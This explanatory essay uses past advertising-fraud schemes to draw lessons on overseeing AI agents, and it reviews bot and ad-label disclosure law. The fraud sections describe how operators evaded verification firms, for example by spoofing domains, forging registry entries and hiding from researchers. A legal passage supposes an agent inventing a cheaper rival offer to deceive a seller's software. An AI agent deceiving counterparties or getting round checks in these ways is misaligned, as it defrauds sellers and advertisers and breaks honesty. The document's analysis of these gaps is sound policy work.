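# Oversight of AI agents that deal with other software: lessons from advertising fraud

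## How automated advertising works, and what its rules assume about people

Online advertisers buy space on web pages, in apps and on internet-connected televisions. Much of the trade is programmatic, meaning that software buys and sells the space, usually through an auction that runs while a page loads. Other software delivers the ads, counts the audience and calculates the bill. WPP Media, a large buyer of advertising, forecast global ad revenue of $1.3 trillion across all media for 2026 (quoted in Digital Applied, 2026).

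Since no person reviews each sale, a program that imitates an audience can collect money that advertisers meant to spend on a real one. The industry has dealt with this problem for about two decades, and AI agents now raise a related one. An AI agent is a system built on an AI model that takes actions, such as browsing, buying or calling other programs, with little step-by-step human direction. It often deals with an automated counterparty, which is software on the other side of a transaction that accepts, prices, counts or pays without a person reviewing each case. *AI agents now buy media, so agencies are metering them* (Rijo, 2026) reported that ad agencies were building audit logs and daily usage caps for agents that had begun to buy real ad campaigns, after a television test returned five times its $25,000 media spend.

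### One ad sale, step by step

Suppose someone opens a recipe on a small cooking site where a cookware company wants to advertise. The site is the publisher and the company is the advertiser. Sellers quote prices per thousand impressions, where an impression is one recorded display of an ad. At $8 per thousand, this one display costs 0.8 cents. That is close to the going rate. The ANA, the US trade body for advertisers, reported average prices of $6.55 and $7.90 for two groups of its members (ANA, 2026).

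**The page loads and a bid request goes out.** Code on the page asks for an ad. A supply-side platform, which sells ad space for publishers, auctions the space on an exchange, where buyers' software bids. The exchange sends those buyers a bid request, a short message describing the space and the visitor. According to EPIC, a US privacy group, the request can contain device identifiers and the visitor's IP address, location and browsing history. Some of the information in the request comes from the visitor's device, including the user-agent string, a line of text that identifies a browser or bot to a website. The sender writes that line and can falsify it. The publisher and its platform supply the rest, including the name of the site.

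Buyers have little means of checking these details. According to *Establishing Trust in Online Advertising with Signed Transactions* (2020), a company has no way to verify what another passes to it in these messages. The Guardian newspaper once bought video ads that intermediaries were selling under its name, and 72% of them were falsely presented as running on its site, according to *Inefficiencies in Digital Advertising Markets* (2019). Sellers may also leave out the user-agent string and IP address, which are only recommended fields in OpenRTB, the common format for bid requests. The publisher and the platform both earn more when more requests end in a sale.

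**Buyers' software bids.** The cookware company uses a demand-side platform, software that bids on behalf of advertisers. The platform compares the request with the company's targets and returns a price within milliseconds. It can first look the visitor up in a list of known bots from a verification firm, which advertisers pay to check whether ads reached real people in acceptable places. But the buying and selling platforms alone decide whether to bid and serve an ad, according to *MRC IVT Requirements and Processes for Pre-Bid* (2025) from the Media Rating Council, which audits and accredits audience measurement in the United States. (IVT is invalid traffic, ad activity that nobody should count or pay for.) A bot can therefore receive the ad even if a verification firm has correctly identified it.

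The exchange then reports who won and at what price, which advertisers have also had trouble checking. Until January 2026 there were no standards for what an auctioneer must disclose. Ben Hovaness, a media buyer at the agency OMD, said in the Media Rating Council's *MRC Issues Final Digital Advertising Auction Transparency Standards* (2026) that buyers "still can't typically see the rules of the game." Audits against the new standards are voluntary, and an intermediary that earns commission has a motive to misrepresent the ad space or the bids.

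**The ad appears and software logs an impression.** The visitor's browser downloads the cookware ad. Under the Media Rating Council's *Invalid Traffic Detection and Filtration Standards Addendum* (2020), an impression counts only if the ad has loaded and begun to render on the page. Measurement code in the page or the ad reports this event to a server. The advertiser can pay a verification firm to add its own code and keep a second count, which guards against a publisher that invents numbers. But both counts rely on signals from the visitor's device, and whoever controls the device can forge many of them. The publisher gains from an inflated count, and so does every intermediary that takes a share of spending.

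**The visitor may click.** Some advertisers pay per click instead. *Clicktok* (2019) describes how this works in an ad network, a company that collects ads and places them on many publishers' pages. The network receives the click, charges the advertiser's account and redirects the visitor to the advertiser's site. It passes about 70% of the revenue to the publisher. If the cookware company pays $1 per click, the cooking site receives roughly 70 cents, as much as it would earn from about 120 impressions in this example. The advertiser has better evidence than it does with impressions, because it can see whether a visitor to its site buys a pan. If the visitor buys nothing, the advertiser still cannot tell whether the click came from a bored person or a program.

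The network also decides which clicks to bill for. Microsoft Advertising's *General and sophisticated invalid traffic filtration methodology* describes how Microsoft discards a click that follows too soon after another, since it may be an accidental double-click, and limits how many clicks it will bill per user. Microsoft does not disclose how it defines a user. The advertiser relies on the network to exclude clicks, even though doing so reduces the network's revenue.

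That conflict has produced fraud in mobile apps. *When Ad Networks Misbehave* (2026) traced 100 cases in which software manipulated the record of how people interacted with ads. In all 100, the code was in the ad network's software kit, which app makers install to show ads, and the documentation described no way for them to control it. The network delivered the ads, measured the response and wrote the report. An app maker would have taken on legal and reputational risk for only part of the extra revenue.

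**The money moves.** In OpenRTB 3.0, published by the industry's technical standards body, IAB Tech Lab (2020), the exchange notifies the winning buyer when a bid becomes billable under the exchange's own policy. The advertiser's money then passes through the buying platform, the exchange and the selling platform to the publisher, and each company deducts its fee. ANA put these transaction costs at 27.2% of spending in the second quarter of 2026. At that rate, intermediaries keep about $2.20 of the $8 in this example, and the cooking site gets the remaining $5.80. The Media Rating Council's audits do not cover this step, as the council sets no requirements for billing and does not see it.

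If the cookware company buys a million impressions for $8,000 and bots account for 200,000 of them without anyone noticing, the company spends $1,600 on displays that no person saw. The publisher receives $1,160 of that and the intermediaries $440. The price per thousand impressions that people could have seen rises from $8 to $10, but the invoice looks the same. An intermediary can profit from the fraud without taking part in it, and it loses income when it looks hard for bots.

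Estimates of ad fraud come from companies with interests of their own. *Inefficiencies in Digital Advertising Markets* points out that a firm that sells fraud detection may report too much fraud to attract business, and a company that sells ads may report too little to reassure clients. Pixalate, a detection firm, estimated in 2018 that 10–15% of programmatic desktop advertising was invalid. ANA's figure for mid-2026 was 0.1% of spending. The difference does not show a hundredfold improvement, because ANA drew on advertisers that share detailed logs and manage their purchases closely. Any such figure also leaves out the fakes that passed every check.

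### The person nobody verifies

Programs on both sides complete the sale before the page finishes loading, and no person takes part. The visitor to the cooking site agrees to no price and usually does not know that an auction has happened. Yet the sale happens only because of the visitor. The UK's data protection regulator (ICO, 2019) explained to the public that an advertiser buys the space because it "specifically wants to reach people like you." The OpenRTB specification defines real-time bidding as bidding for impressions "while a consumer is waiting," according to PPC Land, a trade news site. An impression shown to a bot is worth nothing to the cookware company because the bot will never buy anything.

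The advertising industry has turned this commercial premise into a counting rule: "If a human didn't see it, it doesn't count." That wording is the media writer Nick Cicero's, from a summary relayed by Barrett Media's *If AI Is Part of the Audience, How Should It Be Counted?* In practice, measurement firms start with all recorded traffic, remove what they can identify as invalid and report the remainder. In 2017 the Media Rating Council forbade them to call that remainder "human." Ivie, Gunzerath and Pinelli (2017), in *"Human" Labeling of Metrics Filtered for Invalid Traffic*, explained that even the more demanding filters include no technique for verifying that a person is present. They added that real people can produce invalid traffic, for instance when someone pays them to inflate a count. Advertisers therefore pay for traffic that no one has identified as invalid, without confirmation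 that people saw the ads.

AI agents make the premise harder to apply. An agent might visit the cooking site because its user has asked it to choose a saucepan. The user is a real customer with money to spend, but no person sees the page, and the ad may or may not affect what the agent recommends. HUMAN Security, a verification firm, removes such visits from the count. It classes agents that identify themselves with ordinary web crawlers, and treats undeclared ones as a more sophisticated kind of invalid traffic. The Media Rating Council has not settled the matter. Its *MRC Guidance on Existing Standards for AI Use in Media Measurement* (2026) lists "human-involved" exposure through agents as a grey area. A draft of new standards is due in early 2027, according to Rijo's *Media Rating Council sets Q1 2027 draft for first AI measurement standards* (2026).

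The Interactive Advertising Bureau (IAB), the online ad industry's trade association, met the same disagreement when it began working on how to credit AI for sales. Caroline Giegerich, its vice president for AI, asked in Digiday's *The IAB is developing a framework to tackle AI advertising measurement*, "What does it mean to advertise to an agent?" She said some people regard it as an interesting test and others as deception. The finished framework came out in November 2026. According to *AI-shaped sales often get credited to search and direct, IAB warns* (Rijo, 2026), it cites data in which only 8.8% of the visits that followed an AI system's mention of a brand came directly from that system. Analytics software often credits the rest to a search engine or to people who typed the address themselves.

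### Human-facing and machine-facing rules

A human-facing rule creates a duty only when someone addresses, informs or misleads a person. Labels on AI-made advertisements are an example. The IAB issued a framework for them in August 2026, and Rijo (2026), in *AI ad labels cut clicks 31.5% as IAB issues disclosure framework*, reported tests at New York University in which such labels reduced click rates by 31.5%. The labels work because people read them and react, so if a program loads the ad and no person sees it, the advertiser can comply fully without informing anyone.

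A machine-facing rule governs what one automated system must tell another, or may not misstate to it. In September 2026, some 300 publishing executives went to Washington to support a bill that would require AI scraping bots, which copy web pages for AI companies, to identify themselves (Rijo, *Publishers ask Congress to force AI bots to say who they are*, 2026). A publisher's server could use that information to admit or block a bot, so the requirement would be useful even if no employee ever read the server's log.

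The two kinds of duty differ in who receives the information, and a single law can contain both. The difference matters most when a false statement passes between programs. Suppose an agent falsely tells a shop's pricing software that a rival has offered the same saucepan for $10 less. A rule against misleading consumers may not apply, because the software is not a consumer. A rule that bots must reveal themselves to the people they talk to may not apply either, because the agent has not talked to a person. Most of the false statements in the ad sale above also pass between programs, such as a made-up site name in a bid request or a browser name sent by a bot.

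### What the advertising record can teach about AI agents

The advertising industry has long tried to police such statements. According to *Display Advertising with Real-Time Bidding (RTB) and Behavioural Targeting* (2016), click fraud is as old as sponsored search, the sale of ads beside search results. Fraud later became easier to commit and hide as auctions spread across many exchanges. The book cites a 2015 IAB estimate that ad fraud cost the US industry $8.2 billion a year, including $4.6 billion from invalid traffic. Annual US spending was then $59.6 billion.

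Losses on that scale led to repeated attempts at monitoring. PPC Land's history of the subject describes a 2014 study in which ANA and the security firm White Ops measured 5.5 billion impressions from 36 companies. An industry standard for invalid traffic followed in 2015, and in 2018 US prosecutors unsealed charges over two large bot operations, Methbot and 3ve. The Media Rating Council revised its standard in 2020 and added to it in 2024. There is now evidence of what happened to several monitoring methods after the people they were meant to catch adapted. Markets in which AI agents deal with other software are too young to have produced much evidence of this kind.

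In automated advertising, a program accepts statements it cannot verify, the advertiser learns of events such as clicks only through reports, and some of the companies that write those reports earn more when the numbers are high. An AI agent that buys from automated sellers, or reports its own finished work to a billing system, can easily end up in the same arrangement.

The comparison between advertising bots and AI agents is weakest on intent. Most of the bots that trouble advertisers exist to collect money for fake audiences, whereas most AI agents carry out a task for a real user. The Media Rating Council avoids the word "fraud" in its standards because much invalid traffic has no fraudulent purpose, and it gives the example of bots that archive web pages. An ad filter can ignore this difference and discard both kinds of bot, since neither was going to buy anything. A shop that applied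 the same filter at its checkout would turn away customers who use agents. The shop needs to know whom an agent represents and what that person has authorised, and advertisers have had little practice at establishing either in two decades of telling people from software.

Mistakes about agents also cost more than mistakes about ad impressions. When a filter wrongly throws out one impression, the cooking site loses about half a cent. When a shop wrongly refuses an agent, it loses the whole sale, and when it wrongly accepts one, a user may be bound to a purchase they never wanted. Ad companies can also correct many errors afterwards. Google, for example, credits advertisers on later invoices for invalid activity that it discovers late. This works well for billions of tiny, nearly identical events, but it is much less useful to someone whose agent has already signed a contract or paid for goods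 that have shipped.

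## How fake audiences are made and sold to automated buyers

Anyone who wants to sell a fake audience needs a place in the payment chain and a supply of ad views that software will accept as real. In Methbot and 3ve, the schemes behind the 2018 US charges, the operators ran companies that looked like ordinary ad networks. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Indictment* (2018), other networks paid these companies to place ads on publishers' pages. The operators instead used programs, not human readers, to load the ads on fake pages.

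Those pages carried the names of real websites, a practice called domain spoofing. The seller offers ad space under the name of a site whose space is not actually being sold. Ad space on a nearly blank page on a rented server can then sell for the price that advertisers pay to reach a newspaper's readers. The newspaper gets none of the money and has to compete with counterfeits of its own ad space.

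### What advertisers knew in 2014

White Ops and the ANA (2014) studied 5.5 billion ad impressions before either scheme was known. The study followed 181 campaigns across 3 million domains for 60 days in August and September. White Ops, which sells bot detection, supplied code that was delivered with the ads. The code checked for signs of a bot and recorded the site where each ad actually appeared.

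Bots received 23% of the video ads and 11% of the display ads, according to MediaPost's *Marketers Could Lose $6.3 Billion To Bots In 2015*. They also received 19% of retargeted ads, which advertisers aim at people who have already shown interest in their products. Those bots had evidently passed for shoppers before they received the ads.

ANA (2014) forecast that advertisers worldwide would lose $6.3 billion to bots in 2015. The forecast assumed that the bot rates found in two months of data from 36 ANA members would continue and would apply worldwide. The share of bots ranged from 2% to 22% depending on the advertiser, and from 3% to 37% when the study was repeated a year later, according to ANA's *The Bot Baseline*, so a different group of companies could have produced a very different total. The forecast also left out undetected bots, so it may have been too low as easily as too high.

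The repeat study also found more bots in expensive media, where each fake view earns more. That made video the obvious target, and Methbot's operators chose it.

### Methbot: rented servers posing as homes

Methbot started in September 2014, while the first study was still running. Its operators rented more than 1,900 servers in commercial data centers in Dallas and elsewhere. They used these servers to fake the page, the visitor and the visitor's location.

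The servers loaded more than 250,000 fabricated pages, mostly blank apart from the ad space, under the names of over 5,000 domains. Selling platforms auctioned the space as if it belonged to the named publishers. The programmers wrote their own browser to imitate visitors by simulating mouse movements, scrolling and video playback. One item on a to-do list from June 2015 was to make about 40% of the fake users appear signed in to Facebook.

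Ryan Castellucci of White Ops told the security news site KrebsOnSecurity (2016) that the custom browser let the operators "arbitrarily control the information" sent to ad networks and detection firms. In October 2016 the scheme's leader, Aleksandr Zhukov, discovered that a US security firm's software was not flagging the traffic, and boasted to a colleague that the scheme was "magnificent."

Location was harder to fake because few people browse from a data center, so filters check whether a visitor's IP address belongs to a home internet connection. The operators leased more than 650,000 addresses and created false entries for them in a global address register, using or imitating the names of at least six large US internet providers. In May 2016, one operator told a leasing company to relabel about 261,000 addresses from "commercial" or "datacenter" to "ISP." KrebsOnSecurity found an address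 registered to AT&T with a Gmail account as its contact. A filter that consulted the register was therefore checking visitors against entries the operators had written themselves, rather than an independent record.

In their own accounts, the operators recorded more than 442 million bid requests, 16 million fake impressions and $56,000 in revenue from these false signals on one day in October 2016. They earned about $3.50 per thousand impressions, and fewer than 4% of the bid requests led to an impression. Detection firms often describe a scheme by its number of daily bid requests, which is a poor measure of what advertisers lost.

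White Ops had estimated Methbot's income to be far higher, at $3 million to $5 million a day. It multiplied the hundreds of millions of impressions it thought Methbot could serve each day by $13 per thousand, the average price on the sites whose names Methbot used. Prosecutors said advertisers paid more than $7 million in total over two years, which is less than three days' income at White Ops' rate. Some of the gap comes from price, since the operators received only what was left after other companies took their fees. But fees cannot explain why the operators' records show 16 million impressions on a day when White Ops' method implied at least 200 million. The prosecutors' total is a minimum, while White Ops estimated what Methbot could earn if nearly everything sold at full price.

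White Ops first noticed Methbot in September 2015, when it was small, and followed it until its volume jumped in October 2016, according to the trade news site AdExchanger. On 20 December 2016, White Ops published its findings with a list of more than 570,000 addresses. Industry bodies also held a briefing to warn advertising companies, according to the IAB. Methbot shut down that month, according to PPC Land. Publication probably worked so well because it let any company block the addresses, which were expensive to replace. White Ops valued them at about $4 million.

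The operators then deleted more than 120,000 emails. One programmer privately admitted writing code for the scheme and said that "the companies that get fooled consider it fraud." A jury convicted Zhukov in May 2021, according to the U.S. Department of Justice.

### 3ve: infected computers as the audience

White Ops and Google came across 3ve while assessing the damage from Methbot. According to their paper *The Hunt for 3ve* (2018), they first took it for an ordinary small botnet, a network of computers that criminals control through malicious software. By 2017, 3ve was sending billions of bid requests a day.

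3ve was three linked operations. One ran its bots in data centers and disguised them with infected computers and several hundred thousand hijacked corporate IP addresses. Network operators tell each other which addresses they can deliver traffic to, and mostly take these announcements on trust, so the people behind 3ve could hijack addresses by announcing ones that belonged to somebody else. Another operation hid its bots behind the addresses of other data centers, which was easier to detect but offered more bandwidth. The third and largest did not need to disguise its location, because infected home and office computers loaded the ads themselves.

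Prosecutors charged three men over part of this last operation, alleging that they had access to more than 1.7 million infected computers at one point, about 1 million of them in the United States. Google and White Ops counted roughly 700,000 at any given time. Their figure covers machines that were actively producing ad fraud, which may account for the difference.

Each computer opened a browser window hidden from its owner and loaded a counterfeit page under a well-known site's name. In May 2018, according to the indictment, a computer at a business in Blue Point, New York, loaded an ad for a nonprofit hospital in West Islip, also on Long Island. A location check would have correctly placed the computer in the area. But the page was fake and nobody was reading it, and the selling platform had only data from the computer to verify the page and the reader.

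The operators also used blocklists to learn which infected computers they could still use, and on which platforms. Over about four months, they checked more than 9.7 million addresses to see whether security companies had flagged them. One operator warned the others not to send traffic from a flagged computer to platforms that relied on the company that had flagged it. New addresses replaced about a third of the infected ones every four weeks. The malicious software also stopped White Ops' detection code from loading on many pages, and it would not run on computers that appeared to belong to researchers.

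Companies further along the payment chain had little reason to complain. In December 2016, prosecutors alleged, an employee of another ad network sent one of the operators a list of sites whose ad space sold well and asked for more traffic. The next day, an operator added ten of the sites to a list titled "New companies for spoofing." Three months later, in March 2017, the network paid more than $340,000 for December's traffic. The indictment does not charge the network or its employee.

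Google and White Ops expected 3ve's operators to replace whatever anyone blocked, so publishing a list of addresses would not have stopped the operation for long. Instead, they brought together more than a dozen companies and watched 3ve for months without alerting its operators. They protected their own customers in the meantime, but other buyers remained exposed. Some of those buyers could have protected themselves by checking ads.txt files, the public lists of sellers that sites have authorised. In early 2018, 80.3% of 3ve's requests came from sellers missing from the ads.txt files of the sites named in the requests.

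The shutdown came after police in Malaysia arrested one of the operators in October 2018. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Two International Cybercriminal Rings Dismantled and Eight Defendants Indicted*, the FBI seized 31 internet domains, redirected the traffic that infected computers sent to them, and searched 89 servers. Bid requests from the largest operation fell almost to zero within 18 hours. Prosecutors put the operation's revenue at more than $29 million between January 2016 and May 2017, several times what they attributed to Methbot.

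### From data centers to homes, phones and televisions

Checking traffic against lists of data-center addresses is an easy way to remove bots. The industry calls traffic that such routine checks catch "general invalid traffic" and traffic that takes deeper analysis to find "sophisticated invalid traffic". Once buyers used the lists, they could filter out bots with ordinary data-center addresses. Methbot's operators relabelled their data-center addresses as household ones, while most of 3ve's traffic came from machines that already had household addresses.

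Operators seem to have moved between routing bots through infected home computers and leasing addresses for them, as each method became more expensive. Jason Shaw, who ran the fraud lab at the verification firm Integral Ad Science (IAS), pointed out that earlier schemes had already routed data-center bots through infected home computers. Antivirus companies keep finding and cleaning those computers. Methbot avoided that problem by leasing addresses, until White Ops published them.

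Cheap television boxes now supply both home internet addresses and devices that click ads. In July 2026 the security firm Bitsight found that H96-brand boxes were posing as phones from Samsung and other makers and clicking ads on AI-generated websites (KrebsOnSecurity, 2026). While the television is on, the box usually rents out its owner's internet connection to strangers. When the television is off, the box waits for ad-fraud jobs, and the operators use AI vision and reasoning systems to help it find ads. The websites showed ads only to visitors that matched the fake phone profile, so an inspector with an ordinary browser would have seen none.

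The researcher Pedro Falé discovered the scheme by registering an expired domain that the boxes still sent reports to. Nearly all of the boxes identified themselves as phones. Bitsight estimated revenue of almost $50,000 a day from about 38,000 boxes, and Falé called the estimate conservative because it covered only one of the operators' domains.

White Ops left phones out of its 2015 study because botnets were "not currently a serious threat in the mobile ecosystem," AdExchanger reported, though the firm expected that to change. Ten years later the same firm, now called HUMAN Security, uncovered a scheme it named SlopAds. *SlopAds Covers Fraud with Layers of Obfuscation* (Abel, Kaye and colleagues, 2025) traced it to 224 Android apps with more than 38 million downloads. The apps opened hidden browser windows, visited websites that the scheme's operators owned, and clicked the ads there.

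A SlopAds app committed fraud only if its user had installed it after clicking one of the operators' own ads. Anyone who went straight to the app store, as a reviewer might, got an app that behaved as described. The operators told these users apart with a commercial tool that advertisers use to learn which ads lead to installs. An inspector could therefore test the right app on a real phone and still find nothing. HUMAN instead noticed odd patterns across its traffic data and followed them to a group of websites promoting the apps. Google removed the apps, but the operators kept trying to add new ones. HUMAN could not estimate how much the scheme had cost advertisers, according to Digiday.

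Papyrus, which IAS exposed in August 2026, hid its browser windows behind the text of novel-reading apps. People spend a long time in such apps, so the hidden pages could run longer. The apps passed some of the reader's taps to those pages, where they registered as clicks on ads. A test for human timing would have found it in these clicks, because a person had touched the screen. Remote instructions controlled other clicks and the scrolling.

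The fake traffic scored better than genuine traffic. Papyrus had nearly 25 times the click success rate of other traffic, about 4 times the revenue per thousand impressions, and attention scores about 13% higher. Software that moves an advertiser's budget towards the traffic with the most clicks would have bought more of it. Unusually good results can therefore be a warning sign, but a buying program that treats clicks as success isn't designed to investigate them.

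IAS confirmed the fraud by finding a test mode that brought the hidden pages to the front of the screen. It applied the prices it had observed to a larger estimate of the scheme's volume, and calculated that Papyrus may have earned close to $1 million a month at its peak. This figure is firmer than White Ops' for Methbot because the prices came from the fraudulent traffic itself, but the volume is still an extrapolation. IAS now filters the apps and sites for its clients. In a related scheme called Genisys, IAS found that the operators falsified app names so that visits seemed to come from hundreds of unrelated apps, which hid the few responsible.

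The operators of NewsJunkie, which HUMAN Security (2026) announced in July, generated part of its traffic without any viewer's device, by having servers send ad requests with invented devices, apps and addresses. On internet-connected televisions, a server often inserts the ad into the video before it reaches the screen, so genuine ad requests also come from servers and measurement code cannot run on the television. The operators sent other fake traffic through home internet connections.

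*How NewsJunkie Spoofed Premium CTV Inventory At Scale*, by Herbig, Joye and colleagues, reports 42.2 billion bid requests in two months under the name of one local news app for Jacksonville, Florida. The app was an implausible source for so many requests. It had 185 reviews, while a similar app for Kansas City had 368 reviews and only 117 million requests. Houston supplied more of the supposed Jacksonville audience than any other city, and Jacksonville itself came 21st. Mismatches between the addresses in the requests and those seen when the ads ran were also more than 100 times as common as for a typical seller.

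To hide who was being paid, the operators passed requests through new intermediary companies. Some of these companies had staff photos that came from unrelated people's profiles or looked AI-generated. They sold on to a few longer-established companies, so the final step often looked properly authorised, and some buyers checked only that step. HUMAN described the scheme as disrupted, but the sellers have since moved to other apps. The losses are unknown because HUMAN counted bid requests rather than sales.

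### Who filled in the false fields

The schemes used very different equipment, but they falsified the same few pieces of information:

| What the buyer's software received | Who supplied it | Where operators falsified it | What contradicted it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name of the site or app | The seller | Methbot, 3ve, NewsJunkie, Genisys | Lists of authorised sellers (3ve); few reviews and the wrong cities (NewsJunkie) |
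| Type of internet connection | Whoever registered the address | Methbot | A Gmail contact on an entry in AT&T's name |
| Type of device | The device or the seller | 3ve, NewsJunkie, H96 boxes | Connection delays (NewsJunkie); the boxes' own reports (H96) |
| Clicks and scrolling | Software on the device | Methbot, 3ve, SlopAds, Papyrus, H96 boxes | Hidden pages that researchers brought into view (Papyrus) |

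The operators forged only fields that the receiving system accepted without verifying. When a check depended on something they could not simply make up, such as a working home connection, they used real ones that they had infected or rented. This cost more than entering a false name, but the check then correctly confirmed that the connection was real, even though the audience was fake. Most of the evidence in the last column came from records that the operators had not thought to falsify, and buying software could place a bid without checking any of them.

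## Disclosure rules that apply only when a person is addressed

The people behind Methbot and 3ve lied mostly to software. Legislators wrote the rules on bots and ad labels with people in mind, such as voters who argue with fake accounts or shoppers who mistake an ad for a recommendation. Two of the main rules concern bots and AI systems, and two concern ad labels. Each rule's requirements for an AI agent that deals with another program depend on whom the rule protects and whether it applies only to deliberate deception.

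### Rules on bots and AI systems

California passed its bot disclosure law, SB 1001, in September 2018, and it took effect on 1 July 2019. The California Legislature's *Bots* (2018) prohibits using a bot to communicate or interact online with "another person in California" with the intent to mislead that person about its "artificial identity". The prohibition applies only if the aim is to deceive the person about the content of the communication in order to promote a sale or influence a vote. A bot that poses as a satisfied customer but describes a saucepan accurately may therefore be lawful under SB 1001. Even someone who plans to deceive can avoid liability under this law by disclosing clearly and conspicuously that the account is a bot.

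The law defines a bot as an automated online account whose actions are all, or substantially all, "not the result of a person". This definition fits a fake social media profile better than an AI agent. If an agent shops through its user's account, and the user also buys things there, the account may not count as a bot.

SB 1001 defines "person" broadly enough to include corporations, which matters when a bot communicates only with a company's software. An early draft covered communication with "natural persons", the legal term for human beings. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Bots* (2018) described that draft's fundamental concern as the deception of bots' "human counterparts". The legislature later changed "natural persons" to "another person". The bill's author also objected to purchased followers on an internet "where the appearance of a mass audience can be monetized", which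 is close to the business of selling fake ad views. The enacted law does not address that trade directly.

California has not amended the central section since, according to Counsel Stack's *California Statutes*. A 2025 bill, AB 410, would have required bots to identify themselves at first contact and to answer truthfully when asked, whatever their users intended. It would have tied the law more closely to human recipients, because it applied only to a bot that "a reasonable person could believe is a human being", according to the text in AGORA's *California AB 410* (2025). The State Assembly passed it 77 to 2, but it stalled in committee that August, according to LegiScan's *CA AB410* (2025). In 2026 the state enacted AB 1609, which requires businesses with annual revenue above $500 million to tell customers when they are dealing with a chatbot, as Technology Law's *California Legislation*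 (2026) reported.

Under the European Union's AI Act, by contrast, a company can break the disclosure rule without meaning to deceive anyone. Article 50(1), reproduced in ai-act-law.eu's *Transparency obligations for providers and deployers of certain AI systems*, covers providers, the companies that develop AI systems or offer them under their own names. They must design any system "intended to interact directly with natural persons" so that those people know they are dealing with AI. The rule exempts cases where this is obvious to a reasonably attentive person, as well as some law enforcement systems. It has applied since 2 August 2026, and fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, with a lower ceiling for small companies.

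The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) explain how the Commission reads the article, though they do not bind the courts. Under the guidelines, an agent that can interact with people while it makes a booking or negotiates a contract must disclose that it is artificial and on whose behalf it is acting. The second disclosure goes beyond the wording of Article 50(1), which requires only that people know they are dealing with AI. A provider that cannot predict whether its agent will meet people must build it to identify itself wherever such contact is reasonably likely.

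The Commission excludes "backend machine-to-machine calls" between AI systems, including agents, from the disclosure rules when nobody intends the output to reach a person. It also considers a machine-readable mark insufficient on its own, because the people involved cannot see it.

Article 50(2) requires providers to put machine-readable marks in AI-generated text, images, audio and video, so that software can detect them. Systems already on the market in August had until 2 December 2026 to comply. Because the marks are meant to help people tell AI-made content from other content, the Commission has excluded web requests, browser actions and messages that only agents exchange. An agent could load a page, click an ad and negotiate with a seller's software without producing anything its provider would have to mark.

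### Rules on ad labels

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) acts against deceptive commercial practices, including ads that people cannot recognise as ads. It requires disclosures to be "clear and conspicuous". A 2016 policy statement covers ads disguised as other content, and separate guides, revised in 2023, cover paid endorsements. Under both, the FTC considers how an ordinary consumer would understand the ad, regardless of the advertiser's intent. A company that believes its tiny grey label is adequate can therefore still break the rule.

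Article 26 of the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Services Act* (2022) is more specific about what must be disclosed. Since February 2024 it has applied to online platforms, services that store and publish material for their users, such as social networks and marketplaces. For each ad, a platform must let the user see that it is an ad, on whose behalf it appears and the main reasons the user is seeing it. This duty, too, applies regardless of intent. The act protects any "recipient of the service", which can be a company or a human being.

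The two ad rules place duties on whoever shows or pays for the ad, and neither requires the viewer to prove anything. A human reader of the cooking site in the earlier example has a right to know that the cookware company paid for its ad, but these rules don't give the company a right to know whether the reader is human.

### Four interactions under the four rules

The table shows how the rules apply to an agent that does not disclose that it is an AI system. The last three rows cover exchanges that no person sees.

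| What the agent does | SB 1001 | AI Act, Article 50(1) | FTC ad-label standard | Digital Services Act, Article 26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emails a person | Arguable, and only with intent to deceive | Applies | Applies if the email is an ad | Does not apply |
| Fills in a form that software processes | Arguable, and only with intent to deceive | Does not apply | Does not apply | Does not apply |
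| Bargains with a seller's agent | Arguable, and only with intent to deceive | Does not apply between the agents | Arguable if the seller's agent includes a paid offer | Arguable if a platform's agent includes an ad |
| Clicks an ad | Probably does not apply | Does not apply | No duty on whoever clicks | No duty on whoever clicks |

The email is the easiest case in Europe. One of the Commission's examples of a good disclosure is an AI label at the top of an email from an agent to a person. California's law is less clear, even for email, because it defines "online" as appearing on a public-facing website or application, which may not include a private email.

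None of these four rules targets fake clicks, which are the clearest gap. Under the Commission's reading, a browser action is neither an interaction with a person nor content that needs a mark. The ad-label rules regulate the other side of the transaction. SB 1001 would apply only if a click counted as a message whose content deceives a person into buying or selling something. A lawyer for an advertiser that paid for the click might argue this, but the wording fits badly.

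Article 50(1) also leaves a clear gap when an agent bargains with a seller's agent and neither output is meant for a person. The buyer's agent still has duties to its own user, and the European Commission says it should identify itself to that user at key steps, such as when it asks for authorisation or reports a result, including when it has relied on another AI system's output. The seller's software gets no equivalent notice. If the buyer's agent invents a rival offer that is $10 cheaper, Article 50 does not require the agent to correct the lie, even if the seller is human, because the article deals with disclosing that the agent is an AI and leaves the truth of its other statements to other laws.

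Whether SB 1001 covers the form and the negotiation depends on what it means to mislead a company. The shop that runs the form is a "person" under the definition, and the legislature removed the word "natural" from the phrase describing the recipient. Someone could reasonably argue that an agent that deceives a shop's software for commercial advantage has interacted with the shop. But the law requires an intent to mislead the recipient about the bot's identity, and a shop that has handed its sales to software may have no belief about who is buying. The disclosure must also "inform persons", which is hard to do when nobody reads it. The legislative history supports this narrower reading better than the text does.

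It is also unclear whether an agent must disclose that it is an AI when a person reads its message only later. Suppose an agent types a complaint into a shop's form on Friday, software sorts it, and an employee reads it on Monday. The European Commission describes direct interaction as typically happening in "real-time or near real-time", which suggests that the agent need not disclose. But the Commission also counts email as interaction, even though people often answer it days later, and the complaint was always likely to reach an employee. A cautious provider would have its agent identify itself as an AI in the complaint.

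The answer probably changes if the employee sees only a summary written by the shop's own software. The Commission excludes mediated contact, in which someone sees AI output without interacting directly with the system that produced it. Its example is a customer service worker who uses an AI tool to help write replies. An accountant who opens an audit log six months later seems even further from direct interaction. The marking duty in Article 50(2) may work differently, since the Commission exempts agent-to-agent messages only as long as people do not perceive them. A provider cannot know in advance which messages an accountant or a judge will later read.

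### When the ad label reaches the agent first

When an agent reads an ad for its user, the user may not see the label that the ad-label rules require, because the AI model may leave it out of its answer. The reason for the label remains, since the user is still the person who will spend money.

*Ads for Agents* (Pouryousef, Montazer and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this situation could arise on servers that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard through which AI agents call outside tools. An agent looking for a saucepan might call a shopping tool and receive ten products, with a paid one at the top marked "[Sponsored]". That mark is just part of the text the model reads. By contrast, an audit of ads in ChatGPT found that they appear below the model's response and separate from it, where the user can see them without relying on the model to mention them.

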